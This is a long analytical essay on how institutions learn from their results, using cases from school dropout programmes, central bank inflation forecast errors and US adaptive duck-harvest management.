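The last two rows have almost the same graduation rate, but the remedy is better attendance in one and a different programme in the other. Chance alone could also produce either rate. With 1,000 pupils and a true rate of 82%, the district would record 80.4% or less about one time in eleven.

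The district gets b from the comparison group and s from the attendance register. It estimates t by dividing the difference between the two groups by the share who attended, assuming that the offer of tutoring does nothing for pupils who never come. With 6,000 pupils in each group and half attending, the standard error of t is about 1.4 points. If only a tenth attend, it is about 7 points, which is far too large to show whether tutoring works. A poorly executed programme therefore provides much less evidence about the model behind it. The Bank of England tries to separate causes in a similar way when it accounts for its forecast errors.

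A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, measured one of the middle steps directly. For 30 months, researchers had the Public Safety Assessment calculated for every case but randomly decided whether the judge saw it. Liu and colleagues report that seeing the score made a negligible difference to judges' decisions overall, though it led to more leniency for women, and that defendants' outcomes changed little. The trial is good evidence that the scores had little effect on what these judges did, but it provides little evidence about what would happen if judges followed the scores.

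A success needs the same scrutiny as a missed outcome. Liu and colleagues note that even a weak predictor could improve outcomes, such as by making staff more consistent or increasing oversight of their work. An institution that credited the predictions for the improvement might then spend money on a more accurate predictor and gain nothing.

### False lessons and the authority to change course

Levitt and March call it "superstitious learning" when people feel strongly that they have learned something but have wrongly connected actions to outcomes. In very good times almost any routine appears to succeed, so staff become attached to whichever one they were using. Argyris and Schön give the example of managers who credit a new policy for a rise in profits that came from better market conditions.

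People also draw false lessons from failure. According to Levitt and March, leaders tend to blame failures on other people or outside events, and supporters of a policy tend to conclude that the organisation did not pursue it vigorously enough. The supporters are sometimes right, as in the row of the table where only a tenth of pupils attended, but without the attendance record they can say the same after every failure.

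Practice can also mislead an institution that measures its results correctly. Levitt and March describe a "competency trap", in which an organisation becomes so good at an inferior method that a better one looks worse when first tried. For example, a district's experienced staff might get a two-point gain from tutoring, while a new mentoring scheme would give one point in its first year but four by its third. If the district compares them after a year, it will keep the tutoring.

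Argyris and Schön distinguish two ways an organisation can learn from an error. In single-loop learning, it changes its actions but keeps its goals and assumptions. The district might offer more hours of tutoring or move the cut-off. In double-loop learning, it revises the goals or assumptions. The district might ask whether it should pick out individual pupils at all, as Perdomo and colleagues do when they propose helping whole schools, or whether graduating on time is the right aim.

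An institution that used double-loop learning after every miss, rethinking its assumptions each time, would often be reacting to noise. A two-point shortfall among 1,000 pupils is not a good reason to abandon a theory of why pupils drop out. Levitt and March doubt that organisations can easily judge such assumptions by experience, since people can usually change a routine and keep the story that justified it.

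A correct diagnosis helps only if someone is free to act on it. In Wisconsin, the state produces the risk labels and recommends that schools concentrate on high-risk pupils, but it doesn't require them to. Campbell thought the deeper obstacle was political, because officials promote a reform as if it were certain to work. Evidence of failure then threatens their jobs, so they have good reason to prefer evaluations whose results they can control.

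Campbell proposed that officials commit to solving a problem instead of to a particular remedy. They would announce that they would try Policy A for five years and move to Policy B if there was no significant improvement. An official could then admit that Policy A had failed and still be doing the job. Campbell also wanted a moratorium on research that evaluates particular administrators, because people who feel threatened by a measurement system will find ways to sabotage it.

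The commitment in his rule also has to include a sample large enough to detect the effect, or at least a decision about what to do when the result is ambiguous. With 1,000 pupils in each group, a district that dropped every policy without a significant improvement would, 79% of the time, abandon a programme that delivers its full two points.

AcaWiki's *The Experimenting Society*, a summary of a later essay by Campbell, reports that he also wanted open evaluation records so that citizens could reanalyse official results and propose other experiments. He complained that planners extrapolate from past science but generally don't use the results of their own decisions to correct it.

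### Slow, unethical or out-of-date trials

Trials of graduation programmes are slow. A pupil who gets a score in eighth grade graduates four years later at the earliest, and Georgia State's trial took six years. Early signs such as attendance can shorten the wait, but they may improve without changing whether pupils graduate. A federal trial of early-warning systems in 73 Midwestern schools found less chronic absence after a year. Perdomo and colleagues report no effect on the other outcomes the trial measured, while *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) cites the same trial as evidence that fewer pupils failed courses. Either way, one year was too short to learn whether more pupils would graduate.

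The time needed to learn from a comparison group is a weaker objection when the programme would otherwise run for just as long without one. Wisconsin had used its system for about ten years before Perdomo and colleagues published their estimate. If the state had first introduced the labels in randomly chosen districts, it would have had some kind of answer several years earlier.

The ethical objection to randomising is decisive when doctors already know that a treatment works, but weak when a tutoring scheme has more suitable applicants than places, because a lottery is at least as fair as most other ways of choosing. The Dane County trial randomised only what judges saw and left every decision to them. For riskier trials, Liu and colleagues recommend rules for stopping early, but accept that some interventions may be wrong to test at all.

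Some practical objections to randomised trials have proved wrong. MDRC's *The Politics and Practice of Social Experiments* describes how support for such trials of American social programmes grew between 1970 and the early 2000s. Early on, researchers believed that the trials required strong financial incentives, tight control over operations and a small scale, but trials of welfare reform showed that they did not.

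An intervention's results can still change with scale. Liu and colleagues mention a digital health programme that did well in a pilot but proved ineffective in a larger trial, because a limited staff had to serve more patients and took longer to respond to each. People may also pay more attention to a new tool while they know researchers are watching. In *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*, Campbell and Stanley warned that earlier enthusiasts had promised too much from experiments in teaching and had unfairly dismissed what teachers already knew, and that the experiments often proved tedious and equivocal.

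The hardest objection for an institution facing change is that a result may go out of date. A tutoring trial that ended in 2019 measured the effect on pupils who had not lived through school closures. The rate without tutoring, b, will probably go out of date first, but the district can measure it again with a new comparison group. Whether the gain t lasts depends on how tutoring works. If it helps pupils catch up on algebra they missed, it may do more good after closures. If it works because a tutor notices when a pupil stops turning up, moving the sessions online could remove the benefit. The district can use the account of the steps that it wrote down at the start to work out which changes to worry about.

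A district can also keep running a small lottery every year to see whether the effect lasts. With 500 pupils in each group, the standard error for one year is 2.5 points. If a two-point gain disappeared completely, the district would probably not detect the loss even by comparing two five-year periods. If twenty districts ran the same programme and pooled their lottery results, the standard error would be about 0.55 points each year. They would have roughly a 70% chance of detecting the loss by comparing one year with the next, once those pupils had reached graduation.

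## How central banks analyse their forecast errors

A central bank has no comparison group because it sets one interest rate for a whole economy. Ciccarelli and Kornprobst (2026), two economists at the European Central Bank (ECB), point out in *Still fit for purpose?* that nobody can run a recession twice with different interest rates. But a central bank has a long series of published forecasts and a record of what its staff assumed in each one. Economists can replace those assumptions with what actually happened, rerun the models and see how much of an error disappears.

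### How the Bank of England builds a forecast

The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee sets Bank Rate, its main interest rate, to keep consumer price inflation at 2%. Four times a year the Bank publishes forecasts for the next three years. The Bank's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) describes how staff put them together.

Staff forecast the first two quarters, or three for inflation, using statistical models that extend recent patterns in the data. One set of equations forecasts each component of the price index separately. Another model combines official figures with surveys to forecast output and the labour market. These models don't explain why prices rise, but over a few months they tend to be more accurate than models that do.

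Beyond that, the forecast relies mainly on COMPASS, a structural model of how households and firms respond to policy and to each other. For example, when output falls below what the economy could produce, unemployment rises and wages and prices grow more slowly. Smaller models supply details that COMPASS lacks, including the unemployment rate. Staff and committee members then adjust the results where they think the models have missed something.

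Each forecast also depends on conditioning assumptions, the input paths it takes as given. The Bank takes future interest rates and wholesale energy prices from financial markets, and tax and spending plans from announced government policy. The forecast therefore describes what would happen if these paths were right, which isn't always what the committee expects.

### Comparison with rival forecasts

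In 2024 Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank of England's forecasting. He recommended that staff identify large errors and their sources, especially errors that remain after accounting for surprises in the conditioning assumptions. The January 2026 report is part of the Bank's response.

The typical error in inflation forecasts one year ahead, measured as the square root of the average squared error, was 0.6 percentage points in 2015–19 and 3.7 points in 2022–25. To see whether another method would have been more accurate, staff compared the Bank's forecasts with three models and with the average of outside forecasters. They re-estimated each model using only the data available when the Bank made its forecast.

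The table shows each rival's typical error over 2015–25 divided by the Bank's, so a number above 1 means the Bank was more accurate. The autoregression predicts each series from its own past, while the vector autoregression uses about twenty series together.

| Rival forecast | Inflation, 1 year ahead | Inflation, 2 years | Inflation, 3 years | Wage growth, 1 year | Unemployment, 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
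| Autoregression | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Vector autoregression | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | – |
| COMPASS alone | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.9 | – |
| Outside forecasters | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | – | 1.1 |

The Bank of England concludes that none of these alternatives would have outperformed its own forecasts. That is roughly right for inflation but not for near-term unemployment. The simple autoregression's typical error for current-quarter unemployment was 0.3 times the Bank's, partly because the Bank's forecasts assumed an end date for the government's pandemic job-support scheme and the government kept changing that date.

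The COMPASS row gives some idea of what judgement and the smaller models add. They roughly halved the error in wage forecasts one year ahead, but didn't improve inflation forecasts two or three years ahead and may have made them slightly worse. However, staff tested the version of COMPASS adopted in February 2025, after they had improved its treatment of energy. Although they re-estimated its parameters on old data, their choice of equations still reflected what they had learned since.

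Matching the accuracy of the two statistical models is also weak evidence that the Bank's method was sound. Both models learned from data that began in 1997 and covered a period of mostly low inflation, so they also predicted that inflation would fall back quickly. In 2022–25 the autoregression's two-year forecasts were 3.9 points too low on average, as were the Bank's. The comparison doesn't include methods designed to correct forecasts faster after a break, such as Castle and colleagues'.

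Revisions to official data make forecast errors harder to measure. Since August 2021, the typical error in the Bank's estimates of annual output growth for the current quarter has been 0.5 percentage points when measured against the first published figures. Measured against the figures published three years later, or the latest available, it has been 1.4 percentage points. The forecasters predicted the first estimates fairly well, but those estimates were wrong. Inflation figures are simpler to use because the statistics office doesn't revise them.

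Staff also used a test from Kanngiesser and Willems to look for mistaken relationships inside the forecast:

inflation error = a + b × forecast wage growth

If b is 0.2, each extra percentage point of wage growth in the forecast has gone with inflation 0.2 points higher relative to forecast, so the forecasters have underestimated how much wages feed into prices. Forecasts made two to three years ahead showed this pattern between 2011 and 2024. They also appeared to underestimate how much low unemployment affects inflation, and how strongly and quickly interest rates take effect. The Bank of England treats these results as indicative because they vary with the years chosen and a third variable could explain them.

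### Rerunning the forecast of August 2021

In August 2021 the Bank forecast that inflation would peak at 4.0% at the end of that year and then return gradually towards 2%. Inflation instead reached 11.1% in October 2022. It averaged 10.8% in the last quarter of 2022, 8.2 percentage points above the forecast for that quarter.

A rerun splits such an error in two:

actual − forecast = (rerun − forecast) + (actual − rerun)

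The first bracket is the part of the error due to inputs that turned out wrong. The second includes mistakes in the model and in judgement, along with any shocks that the corrected inputs don't cover.

Energy was the largest wrong input. The market prices that staff used in August 2021 implied a gas price for the third quarter of 2022 that was 77% below the actual one. When staff put actual energy prices into the forecast, predicted inflation at the peak rose by about 4 points. The Bank of England's other estimates give this rough account:

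| Source of the error in late 2022 | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Energy prices | about 4 |
| Prices of other countries' exports, with the usual effect on UK prices | nearly 1 |
| Stronger effect of those export prices than usual | about 2 |
| Everything else, on balance | about 1 |

The first two rows show errors caused by wrong inputs, and the third shows an error in the model itself. For the second row, staff put the actual export prices into the standard models, which produced less than 1 point of inflation. They attributed the other 2 points to firms passing on costs faster and more fully than usual, but only after examining the inflation figures they were trying to explain. This explanation is plausible, since shortages affected nearly all firms at once, but staff fitted it to one episode and it needs to be tested on another.

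The energy estimate also comes from the 2025 version of COMPASS, so it shows what a forecaster with the right prices and a later model would have predicted. The models used in August 2021 might have produced a different estimate.

Markets had implied a rise of 0.45 percentage points in Bank Rate, but the committee raised it by 5.15 percentage points between December 2021 and September 2023. The higher rates held inflation down, so the forecast would have missed by more without them.

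### Inflation that lasted too long

Wrong inputs explain very little of the forecast errors after inflation peaked. Since August 2021, inflation has been nearly 2 percentage points higher on average than the Bank forecast two years earlier, and wage growth nearly 3 points higher. Energy prices fell further than the forecasts made between November 2021 and August 2022 assumed, so using the correct prices would have lowered those forecasts and made their errors larger.

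Bank staff attribute much of the persistence of inflation to second-round effects. High inflation leads people to expect more, workers get larger pay rises, and firms raise prices to cover them. A model by Bernanke and Olivier Blanchard, which other economists adapted to Britain, suggests that this process added nearly 1 point to inflation in late 2023. The committee had been adding its own judgements about persistence to the forecasts, which reduced the errors on average.

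Staff also think that firms or workers may have permanently changed their behaviour. However, a slowly fading effect would look much the same so far. The evidence is also limited, because there are 13 errors in one-year forecasts and only five in three-year forecasts, and the periods they cover overlap.

By January 2026, Bank of England staff had given energy a fuller role in COMPASS, changed how they set their assumptions about future energy prices, built a new model of global export prices, and made interest rates act faster in the models they use to compare policies. They also review the economy's productive capacity more than once a year. They had yet to do the work on wages and their link to prices, where the forecasts had done worst.

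Staff also released the evaluation software as a package, which Abiry, Hurley and colleagues (2026) document in *Learning from forecast errors*. Outsiders can therefore repeat the tests, which is close to the open evaluation records that Campbell wanted.

### The European Central Bank's analyses

In *Learning from misses* (February 2026), ECB economists Bobasu and Pierluigi use a simpler method that doesn't require rerunning the forecast. They compare the signs of the errors in growth and inflation. If both turn out higher than forecast, or both lower, the surprise probably came from demand, such as unexpectedly strong or weak spending. If one is higher and the other lower, it probably came from supply, such as an unexpected change in energy prices.

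About 55 of the one-year forecast errors since 2000, excluding 2020, were classified as supply surprises and 45 as demand surprises. This split was taken to show that supply surprises were more common, but it is weak evidence. A fair coin would give at least 55 heads in 100 tosses about 18% of the time, and errors in neighbouring quarters are less independent than coin tosses.

This method can also give the wrong answer when two shocks happen at once. Suppose expensive energy lowers growth by 1 point and raises inflation by 2, while strong spending raises growth by 1.2 points and inflation by 1. Growth is then 0.2 points above forecast and inflation 3 points above. Because both are above forecast, the method indicates a demand surprise, although two thirds of the extra inflation came from energy. Bobasu and Pierluigi therefore add a small statistical model that separates energy, other supply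 and demand shocks. It attributes the systematic errors mainly to supply shocks that forecasters had underestimated.

The pattern of errors may also reflect a change in how the economy works. Before the pandemic, growth in the euro area tended to exceed forecasts without pushing inflation above them. Since 2023, both have tended to fall short. Inflation may have become more sensitive to weak demand, or high interest rates may have reduced inflation more than forecasters expected. The direction of the errors alone isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

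In July 2026 Ciccarelli and Kornprobst reported that the ECB's models still underestimated the surge in inflation when staff reran their projections with actual commodity prices, interest rates and exchange rates. The remaining error is hard to attribute to wrong assumptions about those inputs. This agrees with the Bank of England's finding on export prices.

Central banks give two reasons for their forecast errors. Most of their models were linear, so doubling a shock doubled its predicted effect, but large shocks had disproportionately large effects. The models also understated how strongly firms and workers would respond, because staff had estimated the parameters largely on years of low inflation. A 10% rise in energy and food prices raises other consumer prices by 0.09% in a linear model, and by 0.12% to 0.22% in a newer model that allows for the state of the economy.

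These two reasons require different changes to the models. If large shocks always had disproportionate effects, the relation never changed, and past data contained too few large shocks to reveal its shape. A curved equation would then remain useful when inflation is low again. If firms have permanently changed how they set prices, there has been a concept shift, and the older data are misleading. ECB staff have tried to allow for both possibilities by re-estimating their main models on a longer history and building others in which the effect of a shock varies with conditions. In their March 2026 scenarios, they made prices respond more strongly when the assumed energy shock was more severe.

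### When a forecast is also a statement of intent

Rerunning a forecast works best when the forecast is a genuine prediction from stated inputs. Federal Reserve policymakers each project inflation assuming that interest rates will follow the path they think best. Their projections for two and three years ahead are usually close to the 2% target, as one would expect from officials who intend to hit it.

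Suppose one official believes that an interest rate of 4% will bring inflation down to 2% in three years, and another believes that it will take a rate of 6%. Both project 2% inflation. If the central bank sets 4% and inflation is 3.5% three years later, both have an error of 1.5 points. The first official was wrong about the economy, but the second official's belief was never tested. A correct projection would be equally hard to interpret, because the central bank might have reached 2% only by setting a rate neither had planned. To interpret either result, an analyst needs each official's planned rate path and the inflation the official expected from it.

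In the speech *Central reservations*, Alan Taylor (2026), a member of the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee, described how investors use the Bank's inflation forecast to predict interest rates. The forecast assumes that rates will follow the path markets expect, so it can miss the 2% target. Investors learned to read a forecast above 2% in the second or third year as a hint that rates would have to be higher than markets expected. According to Taylor, the committee sometimes had to make sizeable adjustments so that the forecast would give the right signal. An analyst who finds such an adjustment years later can't easily tell whether the committee made it because of its view of the economy or to send investors a message.

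Taylor thinks this distorted recent forecasts. Market interest rates include a risk premium, so they have been higher than the path investors expected for Bank Rate. Using them made policy in the forecast look very tight, which should have pushed forecast inflation below 2%. The published forecasts nevertheless ended near 2%. In COMPASS, that required a run of favourable demand surprises, which did not occur because households kept saving. From February 2025 to February 2026, the errors were persistently in one direction, and the Bank revised its inflation forecasts down and its unemployment forecasts up.

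That explanation fits Taylor's view that the policy built into these forecasts was too restrictive. The COMPASS comparison supports it only slightly, because the very large errors of 2022 dominate those figures. It is easier to accept his proposal that the Bank consider a rate path from its staff's models, as Sweden's central bank does. Analysts could then score the interest rate and inflation forecasts separately.

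### From one forecast to several scenarios

After Bernanke's review, the Bank made its central forecast less prominent. The forecast once represented the committee's "best collective judgement" and is now a baseline that a majority considers reasonable. Staff supplement it with scenarios, which trace what would happen under different assumptions. Clare Lombardelli (2025), another committee member, explained in *What if things are different* how scenarios can help policymakers consider ways the economy may depart from a baseline.

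In February 2026 the Bank's baseline forecast was that inflation would be close to 2% from April until the end of the three-year forecast period, as its governor, Andrew Bailey (2026), told Parliament in his annual report. War in the Middle East then raised energy prices, and inflation in April was 2.8%. Taylor attributes almost all of that gap to energy.

In its April report, the Bank published three scenarios instead of a central forecast. It had done without a central forecast only once before in recent memory, in May 2020, when it published a single illustrative scenario for the pandemic. The table shows how scenarios A, B and C combine two assumptions. Committee members later discussed T and M in speeches.

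| Energy prices | No extra second-round effects | Moderate second-round effects | Strong second-round effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow market futures | A | T | |
| Stay high for longer | | B | M |
| Rise much further | | | C |

The assumptions about energy prices and second-round effects both change between A and B, and again between B and C, so a reader can't tell how much of the difference in inflation comes from each. Taylor produced paths for all nine combinations. In the first year, inflation depended mostly on energy prices. The strength of second-round effects made a visible difference only in the second and third years. Even with all nine paths, the committee would learn little from the first twelve months of inflation data about how strong those effects were.

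Scenarios without probabilities are also hard to score. According to slides from Invest Sefton (2026), committee members gave scenarios A, B and C different weights, with some thinking A less likely and others C. If inflation ends up between A and C, nobody can say whether the set of scenarios was a good forecast. If energy prices follow the path assumed in one scenario, though, an analyst can still compare actual inflation with that scenario's forecast.

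Taylor defends the central forecast mainly because scenarios depend on it. Staff build each scenario by altering a baseline, so a mistake in the baseline carries over into all of them, whether or not the Bank publishes that baseline. His scenario T is the forecast that the Bank's usual assumptions would have produced in April. He also argues that households and investors need a view of the most likely path, and that others will supply one if the central bank doesn't. He would add probabilities to the scenarios and keep the fan chart, which shows a range of outcomes around the central forecast.

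The argument about construction is convincing, but it doesn't follow that the Bank must always publish the baseline. In April, the baseline would have rested on energy futures prices during a war, and readers might have trusted it too much. The case for publishing is stronger if the aim is to learn from forecast errors, because an unpublished forecast is easier to forget or redefine after it fails.

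Other critics would put less weight on models. Kristin Forbes, an economist and former member of the Bank's committee, said in Axios' *In Jackson Hole, central bankers see old economic models failing* (2023) that model errors had grown and that officials should watch incoming data and be ready to raise or cut interest rates. Watching the data can prevent a committee from defending a failed forecast, but the committee still needs forecasts because a change in interest rates takes time to affect prices.

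In July 2026 the Bank put a central projection back and published two scenarios beside it. The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) for that month gives these inflation rates, all with the same path for interest rates:

| | Energy prices | Third quarter of 2027 | Third quarter of 2028 | Third quarter of 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milder scenario | oil 3% and gas 6% below central | 2.4% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
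| Central projection | market futures | 2.6% | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| Adverse scenario | oil about 30% and gas 60% above central | 4.1% | 2.8% | 2.4% |

The committee judged that high inflation was a greater risk than low inflation, but it did not assign probabilities to the scenarios. The fan chart around the central projection is based only on the size of past errors, so it doesn't show that imbalance.

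Four months later the central projection had moved close to July's adverse scenario. The Bank now expected inflation of 4.0% at the end of 2027, up from 2.1% in July, according to TNOnline's *BoE eleva projeções de inflação e crescimento do Reino Unido para 2026*. Hannon reports in *Bank of England hebt Zinsen erstmals seit Beginn des Iran-Kriegs an* that the new forecast assumed oil at $108 a barrel. In July the Bank had assumed $76, falling to about $71. The adverse scenario had therefore been a useful warning to the committee. Rerunning the July forecast with actual energy prices will show how much of the revision came from energy and how much from an economy that also proved stronger than the Bank had expected.

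The National Institute of Economic and Social Research, an independent British forecaster, was much gloomier that month. It expected inflation to return to 2% only in late 2030, while the Bank expected this in the second half of 2028, according to The Business Times' *UK inflation to overshoot Bank of England target for next 4 years*. Much of the difference may come from the interest rates each assumed. The institute expected one more rise from 4%, and thought that rates of around 5% would be needed to return inflation to target in the medium term. The Bank bases its forecast on the rates that markets expect, and before its November meeting it estimated that investors expected 5% by the end of 2027. Anyone who later compares the two forecasts with actual inflation will first have to allow for the rates the Bank actually set.

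## Adaptive management: weighting rival models by results

The Bank of England attached no probabilities to scenarios A, B and C when it published them in April 2026, so later inflation figures could not change how much it officially trusted each one. In adaptive management, an agency writes down several rival models of the system it manages and gives each a probability. It then chooses a policy, observes the result, and raises the probabilities of the models that predicted it best. The ecologists C. S. Holling and Carl Walters set out the approach in books published in 1978 and 1986.

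Johnson and Pine's 2026 preprint, *Governing for Learning*, distinguishes adaptive management from trial and error, in which an agency only watches results and adjusts. In adaptive management, the agency has to identify the uncertainty that makes the best action unclear, choose actions for which the models predict different results, and let the results change later policy. The decision also has to recur so that the agency can use what it learns.

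### One update, and the decision it changes

Suppose one model implies that hunting greatly reduces the next spring's duck population, and another implies that hunting has little effect. After a long hunting season, the first predicts 8 million ducks and the second 10 million, each with a standard deviation of 1 million. The agency trusts the two models equally before its survey, which finds 9.5 million ducks.

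Bayes' rule multiplies each model's weight w by its likelihood L, which measures how probable the model made that count. It then rescales the weights so that they add up to one:

new w_i = w_i L_i / Σ w_j L_j

If errors follow a normal distribution, L is proportional to exp(−(count − prediction)²/2σ²), where σ is the standard deviation of the errors. The first model missed by 1.5 million, which gives 0.32. The second missed by 0.5 million, which gives 0.88. Trust in the second model rises from 50% to 0.88/(0.32 + 0.88), or about 73%. Another year with the same predictions and the same count would raise it to 88%.

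Whether this matters depends on the choice the agency faces. The table gives invented figures for the average yearly harvest over the long run, in millions of ducks.

| | Short season | Long season |
|---|---|---|
| If the first model is right | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| If the second model is right | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Expected harvest, 50% trust in the second | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Expected harvest, 73% trust in the second | 0.93 | 0.99 |

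One count is enough here to change the best choice from a short season to a long one. If the long season had been better under both models, the agency could have skipped the update and made the same choice.

The same count would raise trust in the second model to 98% if the standard deviation were half a million, but only to 56% if it were 2 million. An agency that underestimates the noise in its predictions will become confident too quickly.

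### How the United States sets its duck season

The US Fish and Wildlife Service has set duck seasons this way since 1995. The best-documented case is the mid-continent mallard population, which breeds from the Canadian prairies to the Great Lakes. The Service uses this population to set the general duck season in two of the country's four flyways, the Mississippi and the Central.

The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Adaptive Harvest Management 2012 Hunting Season* names the four mallard models that the Service used for years. Each model combined one of two assumptions about hunting deaths with one of two assumptions about reproduction. Hunting deaths either add to natural deaths (additive mortality) or are offset because more of the remaining ducks survive the winter (compensatory mortality). Reproduction depends either weakly or strongly on density, meaning that each pair produces slightly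 or much fewer young when ducks are plentiful. If hunting deaths are additive and reproduction depends only weakly on density, the population recovers slowly from a heavy harvest, and the Service should be more careful.

The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Adaptive Harvest Management* describes the yearly cycle. Crews count ducks and ponds from the air, and hunters report what they shot. A computer program works out the best season for every combination of duck numbers, habitat conditions and model weights, and the Service looks up the entry for the current year. Each model then predicts the next spring's population, and its weight rises or falls depending on how well the prediction matches the next survey.

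Duck seasons can be closed, restrictive, moderate or liberal. In the Mississippi Flyway, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Duck season regulatory alternatives*, a restrictive season lasts 30 days with a limit of three ducks a day, while moderate and liberal seasons last 45 and 60 days, both with a limit of six a day. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Adaptive Harvest Management* (2024) reports that there were 6.61 million mid-continent mallards and 5.16 million ponds in spring 2024, which made a liberal season the best choice for 2025.

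### What the counts could and could not teach

By 2005 only one of the two questions had a clear answer. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *AHM Report 2005* (2005) put 91% of the weight on weak density dependence but only 58% on additive mortality, a result it called equivocal. If the Service began with equal weights on both accounts of mortality, ten years of counts had shifted them less than the single count did in the example above.

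This is probably because the season hardly varied. Suppose analysts fit an additive and a compensatory model to years in which hunters shot 10% of the ducks and 70% survived the year. The fitted additive model implies that 78% would survive without hunting, since 90% of 78% is about 70%. The fitted compensatory model implies that 70% would survive with or without hunting.

| Share of ducks shot | Survivors per 100, additive | Survivors per 100, compensatory |
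|---|---|---|
| None | 78 | 70 |
| 10% | 70 | 70 |
| 20% | 62 | 70 |

As long as hunters keep taking 10%, the models make the same prediction, so duck counts can't show which is right. Scott Boomer, a biologist who helps run the programme, said on the Ducks Unlimited Podcast that seasons had been liberal throughout its first 25 years. He reported "really strong support" for weak density dependence and some support for additive mortality, much the same result as in 2005. Duck numbers varied much more than seasons did, with counts between 6.2 and 11.9 million since 1992, which probably explains why the Service learned more about the effects of density than about the effects of hunting.

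The amount of evidence in each count grows with the square of the gap between the predictions. If the predictions are 2 million apart and the standard deviation is 1 million, two counts will typically raise trust in the right model from 50% to above 95%. If the predictions are half a million apart, reaching 95% takes about 24 years of counts.

The Service could have learned faster by alternating liberal and restrictive seasons. But hunters would have lost half the season in the restrictive years, and the results might not have changed the Service's choice. Johnson and Pine cite Walters's argument that many programmes fail because institutions avoid experimental policies. Avoiding them may have been sensible in the duck case, though it leaves the Service with little direct evidence about how a much shorter season would affect ducks if their numbers fell sharply.

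### When every model is wrong

The weights always add up to one, so they rank the models without showing whether any of them is good. Suppose the survey in the first example had found 13 million ducks. The second model would have missed by three standard deviations, which should happen about once in 370 years if the model is right. Its weight would still have risen from 50% to 99.97%, because the first model did even worse. An agency therefore also has to check whether each count falls within each model's margin of error, and look for new models when all of them fail.

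The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Adaptive Harvest Management* (2002) corrected estimates of mallard population growth that had been 11% too high, enough to produce a forecast of nearly 8.9 million for a population that was stable at 8 million. Shifting weight between rival models cannot remove such a bias if they all share it. The Service also changed its updating method that year to allow for all the error in the predictions, which guards against the false confidence caused by too small a standard deviation.

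In 2020 the Service replaced the four mallard models with one that combines counts, banding records and harvest data, and it re-estimates the model's parameters every year. The strength of density dependence and the effect of hunting on survival can take any value within a range, so the model can represent partly compensated hunting losses, which neither of the old extremes could. The Service's later reports give parameter estimates for these mallards instead of four model weights. The updating follows the same logic, but it spreads trust over a range of values instead of four models.

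A flexible parameter can still absorb errors from elsewhere. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's separate model for western mallards multiplies the harvest by a scaling factor, which would be 1 if hunting deaths were additive. The middle estimate is 0.57 for the southern Pacific Flyway but 1.29 for Alaska. Compensation can't explain a value above 1, and the Service warns readers to interpret the factor cautiously because it isn't based on a biological mechanism.

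Replacing a rule can affect hunters far more than a yearly update does. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Adaptive Harvest Management Hunting Season Report 2024* gave a limit of one northern pintail a day for the 2024 season, based on a count of 2.22 million. A year later the count had fallen to 1.97 million, but the limit rose to three because the Service had adopted a new pintail model and strategy. The change may well be right, but most of the learning happened when specialists rebuilt the model, which the formula for updating weights doesn't cover.

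The method also depends on a count to compare with the models' predictions. The pandemic stopped the main survey in 2020 and 2021, so the Service used its models' own estimates instead. Those estimates were enough to set a season, but they couldn't be used to test the models that produced them.

### Old evidence in a changing habitat

Bayes' rule in this form gives a count from 1996 as much influence as one from last year, which is right only if the same model has been correct throughout. If ten counts in a row favour the second model as strongly as the count of 9.5 million did, that model's weight rises to 99.995%. If the habitat then changes so that the first model becomes correct, and each new count favours it just as strongly, it will take ten more years before the agency gives the two models equal weight again.

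Analysts can shorten this delay by giving old evidence less weight. If they reduce the accumulated evidence by a fifth each year before adding the new count, the first model overtakes the second in the third year after the change. But this also limits how far weak evidence can accumulate. If the predictions were only half a million apart, average trust in the right model would stay at about 65%, however long the agency waited.

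This concern is practical for mallards, which numbered 5.9 million across the traditional survey area in 2026, according to a survey summary carried by HuntingLife. That was 11% fewer than the year before and 26% below the long-term average. The Service uses a different area to set the mid-continent season. A drought that dries up ponds is largely covariate shift, because the Service counts ponds. If the remaining ponds support fewer ducklings than they used to, that is concept shift, and older counts will make the population look more resilient than it is.

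Ducks Unlimited is a conservation group with many hunters among its members. Speakers in its *Waterfowl Season Outlook* blamed drought and lost wetlands for the decline and rejected claims that current hunting rules had caused it. An unchanged season is a poor explanation for a fall in numbers, but a shorter season might still help. The evidence on this is still thin, for the reason given above. The group expects the Service to recommend liberal seasons again for 2027–28.

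### Revising the goals and the rules

The programme's formal aim for mid-continent mallards is the largest total harvest over the long run, which requires the population to survive. Officials qualified this aim in 2003, when the Flyway Councils, which represent the states along each migration route, asked the Service to rule out a closed season whenever the count was at least 5.5 million. In 2008 the Service stopped including Alaska's mallards in this population and had to lower the threshold. Subtracting an old Alaskan count gave 5.25 million, but simulations showed 70% more closed seasons at that level. The Service settled on 4.75 million, which kept the expected results about the same.

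In 2018 the Service began basing the general duck season in the Atlantic Flyway on four species other than mallards, and it changed the goal to 98% of the maximum harvest. Giving up the last 2% adds a good deal of safety. In the simplest version of the population model, the yearly harvest that keeps numbers steady is rN(1 − N/K), where N is the population, r its growth rate and K the number the habitat can hold. Harvest is highest when N is half of K, and it falls to 98% of that maximum when there are about 14% more ducks.

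In their preprint, Johnson and Pine report that managers came to see that harvest size was a poor measure of what people valued, which was taking part in hunting and enjoying it. They count this as double-loop learning because it questioned the goal itself. Yet in the report for the 2025 season, the official objective for mid-continent mallards was still the harvest.

Changing the objective might not make the choice of season easier. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Process for Authorizing Seasonal Migratory Game Bird Hunting* (2026) states that yearly adjustments to seasons and bag limits have not changed hunter participation. If so, the Service has little reason to prefer one season to another for its effect on participation. But that evidence comes largely from small adjustments, so it is a weak guide to what hunters would do if a 60-day season were cut to 30 days.

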